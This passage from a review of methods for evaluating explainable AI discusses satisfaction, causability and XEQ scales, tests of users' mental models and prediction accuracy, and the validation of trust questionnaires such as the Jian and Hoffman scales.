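The causability score is easy to misread as a percentage, because the lowest possible score is 0.20 and someone who is neutral on every item gets 0.60. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) treats 0.68 as an average response and credits the figure to Holzinger and colleagues, but they give 68 out of 100 as the average for the usability scale. That scale starts at zero, so a 68 corresponds to an average rating of 3.72 per item, which would be 0.74 on the causability scale. Even 0.74 would be a poor benchmark, because there is no reason to expect explanations to get the same ratings as software in general.

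The evidence for this scale is thin. Holzinger and colleagues announced an evaluation study but reported results from only the single doctor. Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, describe its validation as limited to one small medical pilot. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, translated the Holzinger scale into Italian, had its content validity assessed and interviewed users about the questions. This work helps show that the items are relevant and that people understand them, but not that high scores go with better understanding or decisions.

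It is also unclear what the total measures. *Measures for explainable AI* notes that the items cover both the goodness of explanations and users' satisfaction with them. Some items are about the data or the interface. One is about whether the explanations helped the respondent "understand causality", which could mean the causes of a disease or the causes of the program's output. Most machine-learning models learn correlations, as Holzinger and colleagues point out, so a user who strongly agrees with this item may have mistaken a correlation for a cause.

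Suppose the tumor doctor fills in both scales after using the program for a month. The program now gives written rationales, which she finds clear. But they load slowly, she can't adjust their level of detail, and they lack the references to medical guidelines that she wants.

| Satisfaction Scale (2018) | Rating | System Causability Scale | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understand how it works | 5 | The data include all relevant causal factors | 2 |
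| Satisfying | 4 | I understood it in the context of my work | 5 |
| Enough detail | 4 | I could change the level of detail | 1 |
| Seems complete | 4 | I needed no support | 3 |
| Tells me how to use it | 4 | It helped me understand causality | 2 |
| Useful to my goals | 5 | I could use it with what I know | 4 |
| Shows how accurate it is | 3 | No inconsistencies | 4 |
| Shows when to trust it | 3 | Most people would learn it quickly | 3 |
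| | | No more references needed | 2 |
| | | Timely and efficient | 2 |
| **Average** | **4.0** | **Sum of 28, divided by 50** | **0.56** |

Her ratings are clearly positive on the satisfaction scale and slightly negative on the causability scale, where they average 2.8. A developer who saw only the satisfaction ratings would leave the rationales alone, while one who saw only the causability ratings might start by making the rationales load faster. Neither developer would know from the ratings whether the rationales are true.

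### XEQ and the Silva questionnaire

The satisfaction scale measures satisfaction with a single explanation, but a user might ask a chatbot why the bank refused her loan, then how it calculated her risk score, then what similar applicants did. Wijekoon and colleagues designed the XAI Experience Quality (XEQ) scale to rate the whole exchange.

Wijekoon and colleagues collected 33 items from the goodness checklist, the satisfaction scale, the causability scale and a trust scale, and wrote seven more about interaction. After merging duplicates, they had 32. Thirteen XAI experts then looked at three sample systems and rated how relevant each item was. The researchers kept the 18 items that at least ten experts found relevant. Four of these, including "The experience was satisfying", were found relevant by only ten of the 13 experts (0.77), just below the usual cutoff of 0.78.

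The 18 items cover four dimensions:

- learning, or how much the user's knowledge grows
- utility, or how much the experience helps with the task
- fulfilment, or how well it meets the user's goals for the explanation
- engagement, or the quality of the interaction

Respondents rate each item from 1 to 5. A respondent's score is the average of their ratings, and designers can use the averages for each dimension to see where the system is weak.

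For the main test, 238 people took the role of a student choosing courses or a welfare applicant and saw either a good or a bad version of the system's explanations. The bad version had less variety and fitted the user's questions and knowledge less well. Total scores averaged about 71 out of 90 for the good versions and 58 for the bad ones. But individual scores overlapped a lot. When Wijekoon and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from the answers which version someone had seen, it was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Thirty-five of the students answered again four weeks later, and their two scores correlated at 0.76.

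This is much better evidence than the satisfaction and causability scales have, but it has gaps. Participants rated interactions they had watched on video rather than their own. An alpha of 0.956 is high enough to suggest that some items repeat each other. The exploratory factor analysis found one dominant factor. A follow-up analysis showed that each item fits its assigned dimension, but this does not establish that the four dimensions are distinct, so designers should be careful about reading much into a low score on just one. Wijekoon and colleagues did not compare XEQ with existing scales, partly because they had taken items from the closest one. They also did not check the scores against what participants understood.

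In a study with 286 participants, scores on the questionnaire from Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, correlated with measures of trust and of performance. According to Wachowiak and colleagues, the questionnaire has 30 items on simulatability (whether users feel they could apply the explanations to new cases), transparency and usability.

Some of its items are negative, such as "I would not understand how to apply the explanations to new questions", so a respondent who agrees with everything does not get a perfect score. A correlation between scores and performance may not mean that the explanations helped, because people who find a task easy may both do well and like the explanations. To rule this out, researchers would have to vary the quality of the explanations and see whether scores and performance change together. The simulatability items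 also measure only how well respondents feel they understand.

### Ratings during a simulated diagnosis

In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, Alam and Mueller (2021) collected ratings repeatedly as a case unfolded. Eighty psychology students played patients with stomach pain, diarrhea and other symptoms who consulted a simulated AI called MediBot over six imaginary weeks. The session took about 20 minutes, with short crosswords between the weeks. MediBot first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely condition given the symptoms. The patients improved briefly, then got worse. MediBot eventually ordered more tests and found celiac disease.

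A control group received no explanations. A second group received a global explanation, one about the system in general. This was a tutorial at the start on how MediBot tries the most likely diagnosis first, with one example where this worked and one where it failed at first. A third group received local explanations, which justified each week's decision with text and a chart of each disease's probability.

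After each week, the students rated satisfaction, trust, accuracy, sufficiency, usefulness and completeness from 1 to 21. These attributes come from the satisfaction scale, but the study did not use the scale's standard items or format.

Local explanations helped most around the change of diagnosis, when they typically prevented a drop in the ratings. Average satisfaction over all six weeks did not differ significantly between the groups. The tutorial had warned students about this kind of error, but those students were no more satisfied than the control group when it happened.

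At the end, however, students who had seen either the tutorial or local explanations agreed more than the control group that MediBot was following a systematic method and that they understood why it had changed its conclusion. Alam and Mueller write that the tutorial worked better than local explanations on this measure, but their pairwise comparisons show no significant difference between the two.

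A second experiment, with 113 students, compared no explanation with three kinds of local explanation: written rationales alone, rationales with charts, and rationales with examples of similar patients. In the middle weeks, rationales with charts or examples raised satisfaction, while rationales alone did not. By the end, when MediBot had found the right diagnosis, all four groups were about equally satisfied. The stage of the illness affected satisfaction much more than the type of explanation did.

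Satisfaction ratings therefore seem to depend strongly on how things are going for the user at that moment. MediBot's reasoning was sound throughout, but its ratings fell when the patient got worse. In the second experiment, a researcher would have found a clear benefit from explanations by giving the scale only in the middle, but no difference by giving it only at the end. The students were not ill, and real patients might react more strongly.

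### Satisfying but wrong explanations

The main objection to satisfaction ratings is that a fluent explanation can score highly even if it is false. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation* (2025) argues that subjective measures show only users' opinions, not whether an explanation works, and calls for measures based on observable behavior. Wachowiak and colleagues add that user ratings cannot establish faithfulness.

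This problem is hard to avoid with these rating items. Users can tell whether an explanation is clear, but they usually can't tell whether it is complete, because they don't know what it left out. If the tumor program relies on the ruler in the image but its rationale mentions only a ragged edge, the doctor has no reason to lower her rating. The validation studies do not settle how often this happens, because they compared good explanations with ones that were worse in several ways at once. The crucial comparison is between a true explanation and an equally fluent false one. If both got the same ratings, satisfaction would not indicate whether an explanation is true.

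One reply is that satisfaction measures acceptance, which matters in its own right because even a faithful explanation doesn't help if it annoys people so much that they close the program. Alam and Mueller argue that patients might ignore an accurate diagnosis that comes without an explanation. They add that when the diagnosis changes, real patients might give up on the system, seek a second opinion or stop following its advice.

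The reply is correct but limited, as their own scenario shows. MediBot's patients spent several weeks on a diet for the wrong disease. A second opinion would have been a good idea, and an explanation that kept them satisfied could have delayed the correct diagnosis. The students also had no option to leave, so the experiments did not test whether satisfied patients stay.

Low ratings are easier to act on than high ones. If doctors find a rationale confusing or too short, the designers have something to fix, whether or not it is faithful. The designers still have to check that a highly rated rationale is faithful and test what the doctors learned from it.

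## Testing users' mental models

A doctor who is satisfied with a tumor program's explanations may still misunderstand how it works. Researchers test her understanding by asking her to explain the program or predict what it will do. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, describes a good mental model as one that helps a user interpret, predict and mentally simulate a system and understand its limits, but few tests cover all of these abilities.

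### Getting people to explain a system

Psychologists studied mental models of machines long before XAI existed, and *Measures for explainable AI* collects their methods. Six of them appear below, applied to the tumor program.

| Method | What the doctor does | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think-aloud | Says what she is thinking while she classifies images | Gives rich detail | Transcribing and analyzing the recordings takes a long time |
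| Retrospection | Describes her reasoning afterward, perhaps while watching a replay | Works as an interview or a short questionnaire | She may overestimate how well she understands |
| Teach-back | Explains in her own words how the program works | Explaining helps her learn | She may overestimate how well she understands, and her answers take time to analyze |
| Diagramming | Draws the program's parts and the links between them | Gives a thorough picture, with any kind of link | Takes time |
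| Glitch detection | Looks for mistakes in an explanation of the program | Can reveal where her own understanding is wrong or too simple | The researcher has to plant the mistakes, and she may explain them away |
| ShadowBox Lite | Lists what is good and bad about an explanation, then compares her list with an expert's | Quick | May bring out only part of what she thinks |

People rarely volunteer everything they know, so most of these methods work better with prompts. One useful prompt is to ask the doctor whether she can imagine situations in which the program would make a bad decision. Without this prompt, she might describe the saliency maps at length and never mention blurred images.

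Researchers also have to watch for "knowledge shields", which are arguments that let people keep an oversimplified view. If the doctor believes the program looks only at the tumor's edge, she might dismiss contrary evidence as a bad scan.

Because explaining something helps people learn it, these methods can change the understanding they are meant to measure. Suppose one group of doctors sees explanations and then does a teach-back, while another group does neither. If the first group later predicts the program's behavior better, the researcher can't tell whether the explanations or the teach-back helped, so both groups should do the teach-back.

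### Scoring an account of cruise control

After collecting the doctors' accounts, a researcher has to score them. The usual method is propositional analysis, which Hoffman and colleagues illustrate with an expert's account of a car's cruise control. In that account, a control unit calculates the car's speed from the drive shaft's rotation, which it detects using a magnet on the shaft. The unit also controls an electric motor connected to the accelerator linkage. The cruise control keeps adjusting the engine speed until it disengages.

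Hoffman and colleagues count ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions in this account but list only a few of each. This breakdown gives the same totals:

- **Concepts:** control unit, drive shaft, drive shaft rotation, magnet, car, car speed, electric motor, accelerator linkage, cruise control, engine speed
- **Relations:** mounted on, detects, calculates, controls, connected to, adjusts, disengages
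- **Propositions:** the magnet is mounted on the drive shaft; the unit detects the shaft's rotation; the unit calculates the car's speed; the unit controls the motor; the motor is connected to the accelerator linkage; the cruise control keeps adjusting the engine speed until it disengages

Two people should code the same accounts and check that they agree, because coders may differ on whether "engine" and "engine speed" are separate concepts.

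Suppose a user writes: "The control unit works out how fast the car is going. It runs an electric motor connected to the accelerator linkage." This covers five of the ten concepts (50%), three of the seven relations (43%) and three of the six propositions (50%).

To measure completeness, the researcher has to divide the number of items that the user's account shares with the expert's by the total number of items in the expert's account. Hoffman and colleagues suggest calculating the percentage of items in the user's account that are also in the expert's, and say that this can suggest completeness. Read literally, their measure would give this user 100%, because everything she wrote is in the expert's account, but it would also give 100% to someone who wrote only that the motor is connected to the accelerator linkage. Their percentage shows how much of what the user said the expert would agree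 with, which is worth reporting separately.

Even a complete account may not be useful. Another driver might know only that basic cruise control holds a set speed, doesn't slow down for the car ahead, and switches off when she brakes. She would match at most one of the expert's six propositions, but she knows what she needs to avoid a crash, while the driver who scored 50% might not. Scoring by overlap counts the magnet as much as the way to disengage the system, and it gives no credit for anything the expert left out. To measure usefulness, a researcher could list what users have to know to make good decisions and score only that.

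### Sound explanations and complete explanations

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) used mental-model scores to study how much an explanation should contain. They call an explanation sound if what it contains is true of the system, so a simplified rule that only approximates the system's reasoning is less sound. They call it complete if it covers the whole system, so an explanation that accurately describes only part of the reasoning is less complete.

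Seventeen people without a computer science background listened to up to eight songs from a music recommender. The system found artists through listeners with similar tastes, then picked songs with a set of 100 decision trees. Participants got paper explanations in one of four versions: high in both soundness and completeness, medium in both, sound but incomplete, or complete but unsound. The sound versions showed a sample of the real decision trees, while the unsound version replaced them with a rule about a single feature, such as loudness. The complete versions showed more of the similar listeners and added a flow chart of the whole process.

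After each song, a researcher asked why the participant thought the system had recommended it. Kulesza and colleagues subtracted the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. Three of the four highest scores came from people given explanations that were both sound and complete, and the best score was 8.4. People given sound but incomplete explanations had some of the worst scores. Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness, but each group had only four or five people, so a larger study would need to test this.

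Their scoring also gives the same score to someone who makes eight correct statements and six incorrect ones as to someone who makes two correct statements and no incorrect ones. The first person knows more but could do more damage when trying to fix the system. Every participant assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone, although all of them had a full list of its inputs.

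### Prediction tasks

Coding what people say is slow, so many researchers use prediction tasks instead. For n test cases, let mᵢ be the model's output for case i and uᵢ the user's guess at that output. The user's simulation accuracy is the share of cases in which the two match:

accuracy = (1/n) × Σ 1[uᵢ = mᵢ]

The term 1[uᵢ = mᵢ] is 1 when the user's guess equals the program's output and 0 otherwise. The formula doesn't use the correct answer to the case, so if the program labels a type 2 tumor as type 3, the user should guess type 3.

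By itself, this accuracy does not show whether an explanation helped. For that, researchers calculate a gain:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

If doctors who saw explanations correctly predict 72% of the labels and a comparison group correctly predicts 64%, the gain is 8 percentage points. When outputs are numbers, such as prices, researchers can instead use the average distance between guess and output.

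Users can score well at predicting an accurate model without understanding it. Suppose the tumor program is right 90% of the time. A doctor who ignores it and classifies every tumor correctly will match its output 90% of the time, so good explanations could add at most 10 points. If the researcher chooses test images so that the program gets half of them wrong, the same doctor scores only 50%, and any higher score requires anticipating some of the program's errors. This balanced test measures knowledge of the program, but it doesn't show how well a doctor would predict the program in ordinary use, where errors are less common.

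In forward simulation, the user sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the user sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output for a changed version of that input. For example, a doctor might be told that a program labeled a tumor type 3 and asked how it would label the same tumor with a smoother edge. Counterfactual simulation is closer to what a refused loan applicant needs, which is to know what changes would alter the decision.

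Researchers also have to decide whether to show explanations during the test. In forward simulation, an explanation can reveal the answer. If a rationale ends with "so this looks like type 3", participants can predict the model's output just by reading it. Showing explanations only during training avoids this and tests what people can apply to new cases.

### Which explanations help people predict?

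Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal took many of these precautions in a 2020 study. They balanced test cases by whether the model was right and hid the explanations during the forward test. They compared five explanation methods on movie reviews and tabular data about people's incomes, collecting more than 2,000 responses. Few methods clearly helped. LIME, which scores features by fitting a simple model around one case, improved users' predictions on the income data. A method based on prototypes helped in counterfactual tests. Users' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

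In 2022, Julien Colin and colleagues tested saliency maps on 1,150 people in three situations. Participants studied a classifier's decisions with the maps and then predicted its decisions on new images. Most of the maps helped people work out that a classifier relied on the background to tell huskies from wolves. Some helped with a leaf-classification task that laypeople find hard. None helped people understand a classifier's failures on everyday images. A good result in one situation is therefore weak evidence that the same method will help in another.

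*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) compared written counterfactual and causal explanations. A simulated app used five facts about a person, such as weight and units of alcohol drunk, to classify them as over or under the legal limit for driving. The 127 participants predicted the app's output for 40 people and saw the actual output after each prediction. One group also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units of alcohol instead of 4. Another saw a causal explanation ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and a control group saw no explanation. All three groups then predicted 40 more cases without feedback or explanations.

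| Group | Correct predictions, both phases | Satisfaction (out of 40) | Trust (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group made significantly more correct predictions than the control group, but only about four more in 80. It did not do significantly better than the causal group, although it was much more satisfied and trusting. Someone choosing between causal and counterfactual explanations by satisfaction alone would overestimate the advantage of counterfactuals for prediction.

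In the second phase, people improved at predictions about gender and about whether someone had eaten, which each have only two values, but not at predictions about weight, drinking time or units of alcohol. Since the app used a standard formula for blood alcohol, participants who knew a lot about drinking could have done well without learning anything about the app.

*GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) showed 118 participants, nearly all without medical experience, 12 chest X-rays, six of which the AI had misclassified. For each X-ray, participants said whether they themselves thought the patient had pneumonia, then predicted the AI's diagnosis. The study used both questions to separate knowledge of the task from knowledge of the AI, because people in a pilot had projected their own reasoning onto the AI.

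Participants who saw counterfactual images predicted the AI's labels about 1.5 standard deviations better than those who saw either of two kinds of saliency map. But the counterfactual images were visible during the test and could reveal the answer. A slider turned each X-ray into a version that the AI would usually give the opposite label, so if the lungs became cloudier, the AI had probably labeled the original healthy.

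Afterward, participants described what they thought the AI paid attention to. They got a point for each of two answers that identified cloudiness or clarity in the lungs. The counterfactual group did better here too, by 0.85 and 0.66 standard deviations. This suggests that they learned something about the AI, but the prediction task may have exaggerated how much.

### Simulating a model and catching its errors

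People who can predict a model's output might also be expected to notice when it goes wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a simple formula that multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added up the results. The formula used two or eight features, and participants saw either the formula or only its output. All versions gave the same predictions for ordinary apartments.

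In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own price estimate. Those who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were worst, even though everything they needed was on the screen. Seeing the two-feature formula did not lead people to follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped them.

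The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overpriced apartments with many bathrooms and few bedrooms. The researchers included a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to its inflated price for this apartment than people who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

People who saw the formula had probably been so busy with the numbers that they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. In a later experiment, people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a message pointed out the unusual apartments, the disadvantage of seeing the formula nearly disappeared.

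To catch the error, participants had to know something about apartments that the model did not use, and notice that it mattered. A prediction task tests neither. If an explanation is meant to help people spot mistakes, researchers should include mistakes in the study and count how many people find them.

### How people arrive at their guesses

When explanations fail to improve users' predictions, the scores alone don't show why. Hase and Bansal suggested that the explanations might have been poor or that users couldn't remember all the examples. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) point out in *CoAX* that nobody had confirmed either possibility. They combined a think-aloud study with a prediction task to find out how people reason.

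Twenty students predicted an AI's decisions from five facts about each case, such as a wine's acidity and alcohol content. Some saw attribution bars, which show how strongly each fact counted and toward which label, and they all added up the bars on each side. Others saw importance bars, which show only how strongly each fact counted, and their strategies varied. Some recalled earlier cases that were similar on the most important facts, some guessed the direction of each bar and then added, and others gave up on the bars. A few looked for patterns in the bars and ignored the facts themselves, which doesn't work well because a fact's importance depends on its value.

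The main study had 335 online participants. The researchers excluded another 165 who failed questions about the interface, so the study provides little evidence about people who find such charts confusing. Participants practiced on ten cases per session and then made predictions for new ones, with and without explanations. Even when the explanations were hidden, people who had practiced with them generally did better than people who had never seen any, so they had learned something about the AI.

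CoAX is a computer model of the user. It simulates someone who remembers earlier cases, gradually forgets them, and applies one of the strategies from the think-aloud study to the cases they can still recall. Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted it to each participant's answers to estimate which strategy that person used. When the attribution bars were visible, everyone who wasn't guessing at random seemed to be adding them up. Only 32% to 65%, depending on the dataset, still used this strategy when the bars were hidden. A high score with the bars visible may therefore show only that someone can see which side's bars have the greater total length.

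The model's average accuracy closely followed that of the human participants across explanation types, but it fitted individual answers less well. On a measure that penalizes complex models, an ordinary neural network was a better fit for participants who saw attribution bars (21.3 against 25.7, where lower is better). Random guessing was the best fit for about 14% of participants. Bin Rawshan and colleagues recommend using simulated users to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with real people.

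### Predicting language models

Chatbots can explain their own answers, though not always faithfully. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether such explanations are still useful. The 28 participants saw a yes/no question with the answer from GPT-4, a 2023 language model, and predicted the model's answer to a related question. For example, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car might be followed by one about a sports car. Participants predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

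Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 5-point scale. The explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the second question. Sometimes the explanations misled people, who focused on a plausible detail and changed a correct prediction to an incorrect one.

The choice of test question mattered far more than the explanation. Without explanations, participants were right 82% of the time when the researchers changed a word such as "all" to "some", but only 36% of the time when the second question reversed an assumption in the first. The second figure is below the 50% expected from guessing. A researcher could therefore make the same chatbot seem predictable or unpredictable by choosing different questions. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so these percentages are mainly useful for designing new studies.

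Many researchers now save money by having a second language model simulate the user. In Hong and Roth's wider tests, explanations improved the predictions of a weaker simulated user by about 30 percentage points and those of a stronger one by about 15. People's predictions improved by 2 points, though on a smaller set of questions. On the questions that people also answered, the simulated user agreed with them only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for random yes/no answers.

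Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that simulated users can succeed without using explanations. They had language models, acting as users, predict the labels that text classifiers gave to items such as movie reviews. The classifiers had mislabeled half of the test cases, so someone who always gave the true label would score 50%. With no explanations or examples, the language models scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifiers' errors, perhaps because ambiguous texts mislead different models in the same way. Balancing the test cases makes guessing the true label less effective, but it can't prevent language models from matching errors without explanations.

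Replacing the label names with "Class 1" and "Class 2" forces the simulated user to learn from what it has seen, but an "explanation" that only revealed which real label each number stood for then beat every genuine explanation. Poché and colleagues recommend including a fake explanation of this kind as a comparison, oversampling the classifier's errors, and using several language models as simulated users.

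Simulated users can still be an inexpensive way to compare explanations before a human study. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that fluent wording did not guarantee better predictions. Explanations that used a fixed template to point out the most influential sentence in a text were especially helpful. People may not benefit in the same way as a language model, since they may lose patience with a dull template.

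### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work and rated their understanding again. The ratings fell because people discovered gaps in their knowledge when they tried to explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

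Warren and colleagues warn that explanations of AI could create the same illusion. Someone who has looked at 20 saliency maps can easily mistake familiarity with the maps for knowing how the program works. Hong and Roth's results fit this concern, since confidence rose by more than a full point while accuracy barely changed.

Higher confidence is sometimes justified, though. In the study by Mertes and colleagues, counterfactual images also made people more confident, but only in their correct predictions. Researchers should record confidence for every prediction and compare it between right and wrong answers, because an average over all answers can't distinguish justified confidence from overconfidence.

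Rozenblit and Keil's procedure also works as a measure. The doctor can rate her understanding of the tumor program, explain how it tells type 2 from type 3, and rate her understanding again. A large drop suggests that the first rating reflected familiarity. A small drop is harder to interpret. A confident doctor with a wrong explanation may see no reason to lower her rating, so someone still has to check what she wrote.

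### When the methods disagree

The methods in this section don't always rank people or explanations in the same order. *Measures for explainable AI* cites a study by St-Cyr and Burns in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behavior. People may know a system's parts without being able to work out what they will do together, or they may predict its behavior well from a rule of thumb they can't put into words. In the pneumonia study, by contrast, the same explanations led to better results on both the prediction task and the written descriptions.

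Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method of testing mental models. To save effort, they suggest having only 10 to 12 participants explain the system in detail. If those participants' mental-model scores agree with their performance, later studies could measure performance alone. This shortcut is risky because, with 12 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the .05 level, so the researcher could easily miss a moderate relationship or badly misjudge its strength. Even a real relationship might not hold for a different system or group of users.

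A small group is more useful for designing the main test. A few doctors could think aloud while using the tumor program, which might reveal that they mistake bright areas on the saliency map for signs of danger. The researcher could then include images where that belief would lead doctors to predict the wrong label. In the main study, many more doctors would practice with or without explanations. For each new image, they would then give their own diagnosis and predict the program's label, with the explanations hidden. The program would be wrong on half of these images, and each doctor would also say which labels she thought were wrong.

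## Trust questionnaires and how well they are validated

Knowing when the tumor program fails should affect how much a doctor trusts it, but she could still trust it too much or too little. Researchers who study trust in AI usually follow John Lee and Katrina See, who defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Since trust is an attitude, they mostly measure it by asking people about it. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. Researchers often write their own for a single study or ask just one question, which makes results hard to compare. A standard scale would make results easier to compare, provided it measures trust.

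### The Jian scale

The most popular standard trust scale has 12 items and comes from a 2000 article by Jian, Bisantz and Drury about automated systems in general. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), an earlier report on the same work, describes where the items came from. Older questionnaires started from theories of trust, but Jian and colleagues wanted to start from what people mean by the word, so they ran three studies of vocabulary.

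In the first study, seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged whether 138 words were related to trust, and described trust and distrust in their own words. This gave Jian and colleagues a list of 96 words. In the second study, 120 students rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. The third study used the 30 words with the strongest ratings. Thirty people rated how similar the two words were in each of the 435 possible pairs, and ten of them judged the words as they apply to automated systems.

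Jian and colleagues used cluster analysis to sort the words into 12 groups, based on how similar those ten people had rated them. They then wrote one statement for each group.

| Item | Words in the group |
|---|---|
| 1. The system is deceptive | betray, cheat, deception, falsity, lie, misleading, phony |
| 2. The system behaves in an underhanded manner | steal, sneaky |
| 3. I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or output | distrust, mistrust, suspicion |
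| 4. I am wary of the system | beware |
| 5. The system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome | harm, cruel |
| 6. I am confident in the system | confidence, assurance |
| 7. The system provides security | security |
| 8. The system has integrity | integrity, honor |
| 9. The system is dependable | loyalty, fidelity |
| 10. The system is reliable | friendship, love, honesty, promise, reliability, trustworthy |
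| 11. I can trust the system | entrust |
| 12. I am familiar with the system | familiarity |

Respondents rate each item from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The 1998 report gives no formula for a total, and researchers have settled on two ways to score the answers. Those who treat trust as a single quantity reverse the first five answers by subtracting each from 8, so a 2 for "deceptive" becomes a 6, and average all 12. Others average the first five answers as a distrust score and the remaining seven as a trust score.

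Some items only loosely match the words they are based on. "The system is reliable" represents a group of words that includes "love" and "friendship". "Familiarity" was kept after the first study because earlier questionnaires had used it, even though the graduate students rated it as unrelated to trust. However, the 120 students in the second study ranked it among the five words closest to trust in automated systems.

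More seriously, nobody in these studies used an automated system or answered the 12 statements. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert review in a catalog of questionnaires for human–robot interaction, credits the scale with only 6 of 13 good practices. The reviewers found no definition of trust and no test of reliability or validity. Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and suggested validating it by making a system perform worse, then checking whether people both rely on it less and rate it lower.

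### Hoffman's scale for explainable AI

Hoffman and colleagues built a shorter scale for XAI from older trust questionnaires, including Jian's. Respondents rate its eight items from 1 to 5. The researcher reverses the score on the only negative item, which is about being wary of the tool, and then averages all eight. According to Scharowski and colleagues, Hoffman and colleagues gave no psychometric evidence that the scale is valid. Borrowing items from tested scales doesn't show that the new scale is valid, because a new combination of items may measure something else.

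The two scales also cover different things. Several of Jian's items concern character, such as deceptiveness and integrity. Hoffman's mostly concern performance, such as whether the outputs are predictable, whether the tool works quickly and whether it does better than a human novice. For one Hoffman item, users rate how much they agree that they can count on the tool to be correct all the time. A doctor who knows that the tumor program fails on blurred images should disagree, so a useful explanation that taught her this could lower her trust score.

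Other scales cover more than trust in the particular system being used. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists 19 items by Körber, including whether the system's developers are trustworthy and whether people should be careful with unfamiliar automated systems. Someone could give the same answer about unfamiliar systems whichever system she had just used.

### Rewording items for AI

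The Jian scale refers to "the system", so researchers often substitute "the AI" or the name of their product. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers make changes like this to validated questionnaires in more than half of publications, and few check the reliability and validity of the modified version.

Changing even one word in a questionnaire item can affect the scores because people judge the same technology differently under different names. Suppose one hospital asks doctors whether "the program" is dependable and another asks whether "the AI" is. If the second hospital's scores are lower, its doctors may trust the program less, or they may have read alarming news about AI. Wording can also change what the item is about. A doctor can rate "I can trust the explanation" a 7 because the saliency map looks right, while thinking that the program's label is wrong.

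Some of the original wording is also awkward for AI. The item about the system behaving in an "underhanded manner" is hard to interpret for a tumor classifier, though it makes more sense for a chatbot that can mislead its users. A doctor who finds the item meaningless may choose 1, which counts as a lack of distrust, or 4, which counts as moderate distrust.

### A large test of both scales

Scharowski and colleagues ran the most thorough test of the Jian and Hoffman scales for AI, wording every item to refer to "the AI". Their final sample, after exclusions, was 1,485 US residents recruited online. Each participant watched two short videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and filled in both scales after each. The system worked well in one video and failed in the other.

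The good chatbot gave correct answers to simple questions, such as that a mouse is smaller than an elephant. The bad one claimed that the sky is brown and that 50 is more than 5,000. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one approached a crosswalk without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian. These are the average scores, with Jian's trust and distrust items scored separately and without items 4 and 12:

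| Video | Jian trust (1–7) | Jian distrust (1–7) | Hoffman trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, correct answers | 4.53 | 2.13 | 3.55 |
| Chatbot, wrong answers | 1.78 | 4.60 | 1.73 |
| Car, safe drive | 4.13 | 2.63 | 3.14 |
| Car, pedestrian in danger | 1.86 | 4.69 | 1.65 |

Both scales clearly distinguish good systems from bad ones, but almost any questionnaire about chatbot quality would do so when the bad chatbot says the sky is brown. These videos don't test whether the scales can detect the much smaller differences that matter when researchers compare two explanation methods. Participants also had nothing at stake. They rated the riskiness of the good chatbot's scenario at 8 out of 100, so it involved little of the vulnerability that Lee and See's definition of trust requires.

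Scharowski and colleagues then used confirmatory factor analysis. In this method, the researcher specifies which items reflect which construct, and software checks how well that model reproduces the correlations in the answers. One measure of fit is the root mean square error of approximation:

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

Here χ² is the total misfit, N is the number of responses, and df (degrees of freedom) is the number of correlations and variances in the data minus the number of values the software could adjust. With Jian's 12 items modeled as a single factor, χ² was 2,857, df was 54 and N was 2,970, so the formula gives 0.132. Scharowski and colleagues used a version that corrects for answers that aren't normally distributed, which gives 0.157.

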